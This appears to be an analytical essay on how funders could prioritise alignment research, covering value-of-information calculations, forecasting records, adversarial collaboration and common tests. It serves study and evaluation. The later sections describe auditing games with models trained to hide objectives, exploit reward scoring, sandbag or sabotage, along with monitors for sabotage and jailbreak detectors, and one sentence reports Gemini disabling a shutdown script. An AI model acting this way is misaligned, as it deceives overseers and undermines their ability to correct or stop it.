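*Using Value of Information Analysis to Prioritise Health Research* (Claxton and Sculpher, 2006) describes two British pilots, one for the centre that coordinated the health service's research on treatments and one for NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments to use. The analyses could indicate whether a treatment needed more study, which patients to include and how long to follow them. But the pilots could not show whether research chosen this way was more useful than research chosen by a panel.

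Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Value of Research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group Research Review and Prioritization*, tested whether the estimates changed reviewers' minds in an American pilot with SWOG, a network that runs cancer trials. SWOG's executive committee scored nine trial proposals, then scored them again after seeing an estimate of the value of each. The scores changed for eight of the nine, and so did the ranking. About four in ten members supported adding such estimates to the review process, and about as many were neutral. No comparison group rescored the proposals without seeing the estimates, so some of the changes may just have been second thoughts. The pilot also did not measure what the trials went on to achieve.

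These methods only partly apply to alignment. Health economists can express different benefits in quality-adjusted years of life, and British health agencies have an accepted range for what such a year is worth. An alignment funder has no agreed way to set the 10, 4 and 8 in the carry-over example. It can still use the ceiling by asking each camp what it would recommend if it knew the answer for certain. If no camp would change its recommendation, the funder can skip the study without agreement on any payoffs.

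Energy researchers ask experts what a technology will cost under different research budgets, then use the answers in models that compare those budgets. *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared earlier forecasts with the actual costs of six technologies in 2019. Statistical models based on past costs did better than the experts, and both underestimated progress in almost every technology. The comparison doesn't show whether anyone who relied on the experts chose a worse research budget. But it is discouraging for alignment, which has no long record of costs to fit a model to.

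### Buying information with a small first grant

A funder can also learn about an approach by paying for a small part of it. For example, suppose a project costs 10 and has a 20% chance of success, which would be worth 40. Funding it all at once has an expected value of 0.2 × 40 − 10 = −2, so the funder should say no.

Now suppose the first year costs 2 and the rest costs 8. A project that would succeed has a 90% chance of a promising first year, and one that would fail has a 25% chance. The funder continues only if the first year is promising.

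1. The chance of a promising first year is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 38%.
2. The chance that the project has a promising first year and then succeeds is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%.
3. The expected value is 0.18 × 40 − 2 − 0.38 × 8 = 2.16.

The option to stop makes the grant worthwhile, but only if the first year's results distinguish good projects from bad ones. If 60% of the projects that would eventually fail also looked promising after a year, the expected value would be slightly below zero. It would return to −2 if the funder always continued to avoid putting people out of work.

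The funder and the researchers therefore have to agree beforehand on which first-year result to look for. Agreeing is easier for a monitor than for a theorem. Meeting the hiring and computing conditions on Resolution's grant would be little evidence of whether the research is working.

The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists "information value" among the criteria for its AI safety grants. Its example is an early grant for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety. Other funders were then sceptical of public technical communication outside papers and dense blog posts, and the fund's managers wanted to learn whether videos could work. They now consider the grant one of their better ones. The example is fair, but the managers chose it themselves, and it is weak evidence of how often such grants teach a funder anything. Videos also produce viewing figures within weeks, while a theory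 project may have nothing comparable after a year.

Short stages can also change the research, because a team that must impress its funder in twelve months has a reason to avoid problems that take three years. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, which had shorter review cycles. The Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. They were not assigned at random, so the institute may have picked better people, but the result is still a reason to make the first stage long enough for a team to seriously attempt a hard problem and fail. For theory, that might mean two or three years of funding for a small team instead of one year for a large one.

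### Are the forecasts good enough?

All these calculations depend on somebody's probabilities, and people's record of forecasting AI is poor. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of that happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

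Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

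Forecasters were too optimistic about some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The energy experts in Meng and colleagues' comparison were mostly too pessimistic, so a funder cannot correct for expert bias by adding a fixed amount of optimism.

Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. If the best short-term forecasters had all been worried about AI, or all relaxed about it, a funder choosing among camps would have had some reason to follow them. As it is, a camp's record on this year's questions may be weak evidence for its claims about 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the people who forecast AI most accurately and see what else they believe, but that will help only if accuracy on one kind of question predicts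 accuracy on another.

Critics go further and doubt that forecasting research has improved decisions at all. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), by a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, estimates that funders in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and argues that this spending has not led to demonstrably better decisions.

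Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, answered in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). He was "underwhelmed" by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters had predicted AI capabilities, and accepted that the research had fallen far short of his hopes. But he maintained that it had influenced AI companies and governments in ways he mostly could not make public. His clearest public example is Open Philanthropy's decision to invite proposals for better benchmarks. Rosenberg says he was told that the 2022 tournament's forecasts played a part in this decision, because they suggested that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks and that progress on them would not settle disagreements about AI's impact.

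That is a real use of forecasting to direct research money, and it fits the decision-based measure well, since the forecasts apparently changed what the funder did. But the evidence is thin. It comes from the institute itself, Open Philanthropy also funded much of the institute's work, and nobody has shown that the new benchmarks were worth more than what the money would otherwise have bought.

A smaller example comes from the discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, where one participant had used prediction-market odds of nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating a conference venue. This did not persuade the critic, but the participant had decided in advance what number would trigger what action, which many forecasting projects fail to do. An alignment funder could likewise write down, before it pays for a test, which result would make it move money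 and how much.

Rosenberg also expects good forecasts to become more than a hundred times cheaper with AI, which would make it practical to ask the hundreds of conditional questions needed to search for cruxes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, top human forecasters on Metaculus still beat individual AI forecasters.

A value-of-information estimate can be useful even when the forecasts behind it are poor. In the carry-over example, the 80% accurate test could change the choice of anyone whose starting probability is between 25% and 84%, so the funder doesn't need to know whether the right number is 40% or 60%. Overconfidence is the greater danger, because people who are almost certain see little value in checking. Superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal would have seen very little value in testing whether they were wrong. A funder can allow for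 this by repeating the calculation with each camp's probability moved towards the middle. Moving the theory camp from 5% to 30%, for example, would raise the test's value to that camp from zero to 0.32.

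## What does adversarial collaboration settle?

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and commit to predictions before anyone sees the results. A funder might pay for one because an experiment that only one camp accepts will change only that camp's advice. If theorists think a test of a monitor was badly designed, for example, they will keep recommending theory whatever the result.

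The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named adversarial collaboration and hoped it would be part of his legacy, but he did not expect it to change participants' minds. The method's value to a funder therefore depends largely on whether it can persuade people who did not take part.

### How the method works

In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman traces the idea to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect they were studying. He designed an experiment and got her to agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result came out as he predicted, but within minutes she found an explanation that made it compatible with her view. The same thing happened with his next experiments, and when she finally designed a test that went against him, he explained it away too. Neither changed their mind,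 and they took eight more years to publish the work.

People find it easier to explain away an unwelcome result after they have seen it, an effect Kahneman called the "15 IQ point benefit". Before an experiment, it is hard to think of an extra assumption that would reconcile their theory with such a result, so they provisionally concede that the result would count against the theory. Once the result is in, they know what the assumption has to explain and can work backwards to it. Kahneman did not think such people were dishonest. As they see it, their only mistake was agreeing that the experiment was a fair test.

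He later published a protocol with Ralph Hertwig, an opponent in a harder dispute. They disagreed about whether people stop judging a combination of events more likely than one of its parts when they see the problem in terms of frequencies. Each wanted to win and did not entirely trust the other, so they asked the psychologist Barbara Mellers to arbitrate. With some practices that later participants recommend, the method goes like this:

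1. The two sides write down what they disagree about and check that they mean the same thing by their terms. Some disputes turn out to be about words.
2. Each side records what it expects to happen, and both agree which results would count against which theory.
3. They choose an arbiter whom both trust, who keeps the records and helps to settle arguments about the design.
4. They run the study, or preferably let people outside both camps run it. Everyone accepts in advance that it will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose one more experiment.
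5. They publish together, whatever the result, and describe any remaining disagreements in the same paper.

The extra experiments make good use of the 15 points because they let someone who has just thought of an excuse turn it into a prediction and test it. A funder should therefore budget for three experiments instead of one.

All three of Kahneman's adversarial collaborations on experiments had messy results. In one, he had claimed that people are more likely to kick themselves over something they did than over something they failed to do. Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec had found that old people spend more time regretting what they had not done. Kahneman replied that this kind of regret is wistful, not intense. Their joint experiment showed that it is mostly wistful but can be intense, so both sides had been wrong. Such results disappointed him at first, but he came to think they were likely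 and desirable. Researchers tend to choose experiments that will support their theories, often without noticing, while an opponent looks for experiments that will contradict them.

### Do the participants change their minds?

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 researchers who had taken part in 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 from 13 of the projects replied. About 34% of those who replied said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

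Even the 34% probably overstates how open-minded people were, because the survey asked whether *either* side had shifted. Those who said yes reported that both sides had moved by similar amounts or that the opponent had moved towards them. Nobody said the results favoured the opponent, and five people complained that their opponent had not moved far enough.

This may have innocent explanations. Many of the projects found that each side was right in some circumstances, so there may have been few clear losers. One arbiter of several collaborations had never seen anyone entirely change their mind, but thought that no result so far had called for it. Some people may also have failed to notice that the results went against them.

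A more serious problem is that all 29 respondents came from projects that had led to a publication or were close to one. Isch and colleagues knew of one project whose members had given up on a joint paper and published separately, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Other failures probably never became public. The survey's most encouraging findings, that most conflicts were minor or absent and that 27 of the 29 would do it again, are therefore probably too favorable.

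The share of people who reported a change of belief depends heavily on the 58 who didn't reply. About ten people reported a change. The share among everyone contacted falls to 11% if none of the 58 would have reported one, and rises to 78% if all of them would have. Neither figure includes people from failed projects that the survey missed.

Changing the participants' minds may matter less than changing the minds of people watching. Kahneman's example is research on priming, such as the famous claim that thinking about old age makes people walk more slowly. Other researchers failed to reproduce such results. The original researchers did not concede, but according to Kahneman everyone now knows that a graduate student would be unwise to build a career on priming. A funder can likewise move its money without waiting for the losing camp to agree.

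A funder may also learn more from a result that shows where each side is right than from one that favors a single side. Suppose a joint study finds that a monitor catches sabotage by models up to a certain level of ability and misses it beyond that. The oversight camp and its critics could both claim they were right, and the funder would know roughly when it will need another safeguard.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

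The largest adversarial collaboration discussed here concerns how brain activity gives rise to experience. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the results. The team, known as the Cogitate Consortium, compared two prominent theories:

- **Integrated information theory** identifies consciousness with the ability of a network to influence itself as a unified whole, measured by a number called phi. Its supporters think the relevant network is mostly towards the back of the brain.
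- **Global neuronal workspace theory** holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front, has an especially large part in this.

Leading supporters of both theories helped work out the predictions and approved the design. The consortium registered the predictions in advance, along with the results that would count as failures. Researchers then showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They measured brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors, and electrodes inside the heads of epilepsy patients, so that nobody could blame a failed prediction on one instrument's weakness. For the scanners and sensors, they adjusted their analysis on data from a third of the participants and then tested the predictions on the rest.

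| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person is seeing? | Best at the back, with nothing added by the front | At the front too | They could tell faces from objects in both places, but could reliably tell which way a face was turned only at the back |
| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted. The front responded at the start but not at the end |
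| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts | The front and the back, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back. Support for the workspace prediction depended on the measure |

The missing response at the end was the biggest problem for the workspace theory. In the main analysis, none of 655 electrodes at the front recorded a response at both the start and the end. The same method found that pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere, so it could detect it. The biggest problem for integrated information theory was the missing synchrony, but this failure is less certain because only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas the prediction concerned, compared with 472 at the front.

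The consortium gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. It had adopted Lakatos's view that scientists learn more from failed predictions than from successful ones, and it accepted that each side could keep the core of its theory and change its claims about the brain. That is reasonable science. Each side now has something specific to explain, but a funder dividing money between the two theories would have little more reason than before to prefer one.

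The study also shows how hard it is to keep the adversaries out of the work. Ferrante and colleagues say they kept the theories' supporters out of data collection and analysis. But according to the ARC-COGITATE web page, one of the three representatives of integrated information theory was also a principal investigator at the Wisconsin site that recorded from electrodes. There is no sign that this affected the results, and her theory failed a central prediction. An alignment study would have far fewer neutral experts to choose from.

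### Who accepted the results?

Kahneman had predicted that participants in this series of projects would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously, and the adversaries reacted much as he expected. Supporters of integrated information theory accepted that the synchrony prediction had failed, but concluded that the results supported their overall claim that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness.

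On the other side, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* points out that the front of the brain did respond when pictures appeared, even when they were irrelevant to the task. It adds that the experiment used only clearly visible pictures, so it could not test the theory's most central predictions, which are about how conscious and unconscious processing differ. This description is fair, but it was just as true when Stanislas Dehaene, the theory's leading supporter, agreed to the design. The consortium had deliberately chosen clearly visible pictures so that nobody could blame a failure on weak signals.

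The harshest criticism came from outside both camps. In 2023 the journal *Nature* asked Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, to review the paper. The New York Times (2025) reported that he objected that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that attacked the experiment and called integrated information theory pseudoscience.

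Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, set out the argument at more length:

1. The core claim of integrated information theory is that phi measures how conscious a system is.
2. To calculate phi, one would have to consider how every part of the system, at every scale, constrains its past and future states.
3. Nobody can do this for a human brain, even in principle.
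4. Experiments on where and when brain activity occurs therefore do not test the core claim, and other theories make some of the same predictions anyway.

The theory's supporters answered that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues described the dispute as a clash between two paradigms. In their own, researchers start from experience and ask what could account for it, while in the dominant one they start from what the brain computes.

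The charge of pseudoscience concerns only one of the theories and has little bearing on the method. The complaint about shared predictions matters more to anyone planning a similar test, and the consortium accepted part of it. Some other theories also hold that the prefrontal cortex helps supply what people experience, so the missing evidence there counts against them too. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, conclude that rival theories often make predictions about the same measurements, so an experiment can weaken several of them without showing which is best.

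A collaboration commits only the people who join it. The protocol's promises did not apply to Lau or most of the other signatories, and researchers with their own theories had little reason to welcome a contest between two other theories. Alignment has at least three camps, so if oversight researchers and theorists agreed on a test, interpretability researchers could still reject the result, perhaps for good reasons. Showing them the design first would take little effort. Lau's complaint about brain regions would have been more useful before data collection.

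It is unclear whether the experiment changed many outsiders' minds. Lau told The New York Times that the findings did not seem to have done anything to the theories. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who admired the study, said the most one could hope for was that people other than the adversaries would change their minds. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) reports on a new paper in which Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argue that the grand theories have not proved their worth. But both had already signed Klincewicz and colleagues' comment, so their opinion is weak evidence that the experiment persuaded anyone.

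Two of the consortium's members, Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, have since blamed the field's impasse on a rarely disputed assumption, that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious experience (*Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness*, The Transmitter, 2026). If they are right, a contest between two theories was a poor way to find the mistake, because opponents have no reason to test something they both believe. The adversaries are still willing to be tested. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to examine the same two theories in mice and non-human primates, and Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, is a co-author.

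### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, cited in the previous section, was also an adversarial collaboration. Its subject is closer to alignment, though the disagreement was between people worried about AI and sceptics, not between alignment camps. The participants argued, made forecasts, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, but there was no experiment.

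The Forecasting Research Institute put 11 people in each group. The concerned group consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other people in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

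| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release, so not all of this small change came from the discussions.

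Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years do not explain it either. The best crux the two groups shared was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by around 5%.

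The groups also mostly wanted to know different things. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Results that would reassure or alarm one group would therefore often not change the other's view. A funder who hoped to end this dispute with a single experiment would have been disappointed. The institute's researchers point out that this is to be expected, because people who knew of a question that would settle a large disagreement would probably already disagree less.

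But the study did help locate the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The groups differed widely over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

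They also differed over what counts as a good reason. The concerned participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Theorists and oversight researchers disagree about evidence in much the same way, although in this collaboration the more worried side was also the one that trusted theory more. Eight weeks of careful discussion did not remove the participants' difference, and there is no obvious reason to expect it would in an alignment dispute.

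Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030, and Kahneman's experience suggests that people will then change their minds less than they predicted. A sceptic who said in 2023 that a dangerous finding from METR would be alarming could see the actual finding and think of several reasons why it didn't fit the question.

### Letting language models organise the dispute

Much of the work in an adversarial collaboration goes into establishing what the participants disagree about. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a project that gave some of this work to language models. The dispute was about why people overestimate the share of ethnic-minority faces in a display. The models extracted and organised the competing claims and suggested experiments. The researchers then refined the suggestions into two experiments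 and registered them in advance.

The study varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces on the screen and the ethnic make-up of participants' communities, to separate the effect of being a minority in the display from that of being a minority in the community. People overestimated the size of the minority in the display, and did so more when that group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

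This is a better outcome than Kahneman usually had, but it is hard to say how much the language models contributed because, as Mellers and colleagues acknowledge, they did not compare the project with an ordinary adversarial collaboration. The subject may also have been easier. Researchers can show people different faces and recruit them from different communities, but they cannot test claims about the year 2100 by experiment.

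Much of the evidence for adversarial collaboration comes from people who know the method well but have invested years in it. Mellers was Kahneman's arbiter. Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark worked on this project and the survey of participants, and Tetlock also worked on the AI risk study.

For a funder, the most useful feature may be the cheap first draft. A language model could read both camps' papers and list the claims on which they seem to disagree, and each camp could correct its own side within a day. That would be worth having even if no experiment followed. (Whether AI models should also judge proposals is a separate matter.)

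### When would it work for alignment camps?

Two conditions matter most. The camps need something they can both observe and agree to count, and an arbiter they both trust.

Suppose oversight and interpretability researchers disagree about whether a monitor detects an intention to sabotage or only a pattern specific to the models it was tested on. Both sides could accept a test in which models sabotage tasks in a style new to the monitor. The arbiter would keep these sabotage attempts secret until both sides had recorded their predictions.

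Before paying, the funder should ask for those predictions as probabilities. Suppose the oversight camp gives a 90% chance that the monitor will catch at least 19 of 20 new attempts, and the interpretability camp gives 30%. A funder who trusted both views equally before the test and updated on these forecasts would put 75% on the oversight camp's view if the monitor passed and 12.5% if it failed.

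Now suppose the opponents are theorists. Their doubts are about far more capable models, so they may well give the monitor an 85% chance of passing this test. A pass would then be almost no evidence of who is right, and after a failure the funder would still give the oversight camp's view a 40% chance. The same experiment, at the same cost, would not test what these two camps disagree about.

Some of the theorists' aims are easy to check now, such as ARC's plan to predict a network's maths score without running it. An oversight researcher who doubts this is possible could agree with ARC on a network, a level of accuracy and a deadline. They could then run the network and compare its score with the prediction. Success would show that ARC's method works on that network, but not that it will matter for alignment, and the camps should agree on that limitation before they start.

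An arbiter should be easier to find than a neutral judge for grants. The arbiter needs to satisfy only the camps in the study, can have opinions about alignment, and does not have to decide which approach deserves money. A statistician from another field could do the job with some technical help. The funder's staff would be a poor choice, because both camps would be trying to impress the people who decide their next grant.

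Isch and colleagues suggest that researchers who suspect their theory will fail may be especially reluctant to take part, and a grant that depends on the result gives them another reason to refuse. A funder could pay each camp to take part and promise not to cut the losing camp's funding below what one full team needs. But the funder should still commit in advance to moving some money based on the result, or it could explain the result away just as the camps could.

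Researchers may also face pressure from their own side. Kahneman spent six or seven years writing a joint paper with Gary Klein, a leading admirer of the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. They agreed on three conditions under which people should trust an expert's intuition, but colleagues in both camps had not wanted them to work together. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent members of a camp if its leaders refuse. This would help to get a study started, but it would also make it easier for the leaders to disown the result. Junior researchers have less invested in a theory, but in alignment they may depend on those same leaders for their next job.

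Speed could be an obstacle too. The Cogitate study took seven years from its first meeting to publication, partly because of the pandemic. Experiments on AI models should be much faster, since they do not require brain surgery patients. But if the camps need a year to agree on a design, the model they planned to test may be obsolete by then, so it makes sense to register the procedure and predictions for whichever model is current when the test begins.

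Adversarial collaboration is a poor choice when the camps simply want different things, or when the only evidence both would accept must come from systems nobody has built. If neither camp can name a result obtainable within a year that would make it recommend less money for its own approach, the funder should not pay for the experiment.

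## Can rival approaches be given a common test?

A common test is a task that any team can attempt, so a funder could use it to compare approaches whose supporters describe success differently. If every camp respected the test, it would partly replace a neutral judge. An adversarial collaboration is narrower, since it settles at most one dispute among the people who joined it.

The organisers of a common test have to know the right answer and keep it from the competitors. They must also let competitors use any method, or the rules will favour one camp. The camps have to agree beforehand that success would matter. Google DeepMind's interpretability team advises researchers to ask whether succeeding at a task would convince them that they had moved closer to their goal. A funder would need every camp to answer yes, including those that expect to lose.

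### Looking for a planted flaw

Alignment researchers come closest to a common test in auditing games. They train a flaw into a model, train the model to hide it, and then ask people who don't know what the flaw is to find it.

In 2025 Anthropic ran such a game with a model that secretly aimed to exploit the system scoring its answers. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. So auditors can sometimes find a hidden goal, but four teams are too few to show which methods led to success. Samuel Marks, who worked on the study, later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well, which made interpretability look less necessary. Access also matters, since auditors in a different game who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose.

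A team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent. They planted 14 flaws, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, in 56 versions of one language model. The agent could always chat with a model, and the researchers varied its other tools to see which helped. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

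With chat alone, the agent won 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write many different document openings for the model to continue, and the continuations sometimes revealed what the model had learned in training. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. On models with the strongest training against confessing, they did slightly worse than chat alone.

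The game also measures the agent's skill, so a low score can mean that the agent used a good tool badly. For a model that cheated on coding tests, one tool pointed to programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the flaw.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, built a simpler game. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten facts. Some models explained their rule honestly, some gave a false explanation, and some gave none. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. The table gives the percentage it got right:

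| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's answer when asked why | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching, which traces how much each fact affected the decision | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing, which maps the steps of the computation | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

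Asking the model worked best when it was honest. When it wasn't, relevance patching helped by about four or five percentage points, and the two most elaborate tools gave no reliable benefit.

Planted flaws may be unlike natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that has known answers without planted flaws. A system looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, edits the prompt, and counts how often the behaviour recurs. For example, one model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the system renamed two of the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30. Competitors have to predict whether a given edit will have such an effect.

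An AI that saw only the conversation predicted as well as one that could also use any of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, although all three tools had helped in earlier auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted flaw often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so a tool that lists active concepts reveals it. The cause of a natural mistake is usually something already in the prompt. The tools usually showed both the cause and the mistake, but rarely the connection between them.

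The rules barred competitors from altering the model's internal activity, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were meant to predict. The result is therefore not evidence for or against tools that work by making such changes.

The way researchers plant a flaw can also put a tool at a disadvantage. The original training of the *Pando* models had damaged their ability to hold a conversation, so Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of them by a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that reads a model's provisional answer partway through its computation, had shown no reliable benefit in *Pando*, but its results improved most on the models that recovered most of their general ability. The damage to the test models may partly explain its earlier poor results.

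*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still lists it as an open challenge to make tools for reading model internals clearly useful to AI auditors. A funder can be fairly confident that simple methods are hard to beat at present, but should be much less confident in any single benchmark's ranking of the tools.

### What happened to sparse autoencoders

At each step of its work, a language model holds a list of thousands of numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the model seems to store concepts as overlapping patterns across the whole list. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list, x, as a sum of such patterns:

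x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. There may be more than 100,000 features, but training penalises the autoencoder for using more than a few at once. Researchers then try to name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

If sparse autoencoders worked perfectly, people could read a model's internal state as a short list of named concepts. But nobody knows a model's true concepts, so researchers compared autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt that state with a given number of active features. Google DeepMind's team, which spent much of 2024 on this research, later thought it had learned little from that measure because nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error mattered.

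In 2025 the team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) tried a task with a known answer. They built detectors for prompts written with harmful intent, including prompts that used tricks to get round a model's rules. They trained the detectors on some tricks and tested them on others. The simple rival was a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in x, then adds up the weighted numbers. The team expected a detector made from a few features to cope better with new tricks, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

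Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring 0.999 on the new tricks, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A detector that used a single feature could not fit the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders did have one success. They revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could identify those examples just by looking for question marks. The team corrected the data, which presumably helped the probe too.

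Other tests gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at spotting faults in data. The same researchers had wanted the autoencoders to win, but in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they describe several promising early results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong rival method. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of those features.

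Google DeepMind's team gave the research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it, a milder version of Shlegeris's complaint about mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The team later applied the same lesson more widely when it turned to "pragmatic" interpretability, and it now advises researchers to try the simplest method first, even if that means not looking inside the model. For example, after Gemini sometimes disabled a shutdown script, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

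### Was it a fair test?

Marks thought the harmful-prompt test missed the main claims for sparse autoencoders. He argued that even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce a better detector. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding, for instance by inspecting the features and discarding the ones that looked accidental. Another commenter pointed out that the probe learns from labelled examples of the concept it has to detect, while the appeal of autoencoders is that they might find things nobody thought to label.

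Smith and colleagues replied that this experiment was only one reason for their decision, along with other failed applications and a shortage of convincing successes. But they conceded in their report that they had become unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe at this task.

The team had invested heavily in autoencoders and gave them a fair test on a task where it thought they might have an advantage, so this was not one camp imposing its standard on another. But people who valued autoencoders for discovering the unexpected had not agreed to the test, and neither had those who wanted a complete account of how models work. After the test, a funder could reasonably have stopped paying for autoencoders as detectors, but would have had little reason to give up on fully understanding models.

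The later auditing games are a fairer test of whether autoencoders can help with discovery, and autoencoders have done poorly there too. They had one notable success in *AuditBench*, where they helped the agent notice a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. With each of three other tools, the agent noticed it in 14 or 15 attempts. Some researchers say that such tools are most useful for suggesting hypotheses. But in four published examples involving a related tool, Karvonen and colleagues found that an AI model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

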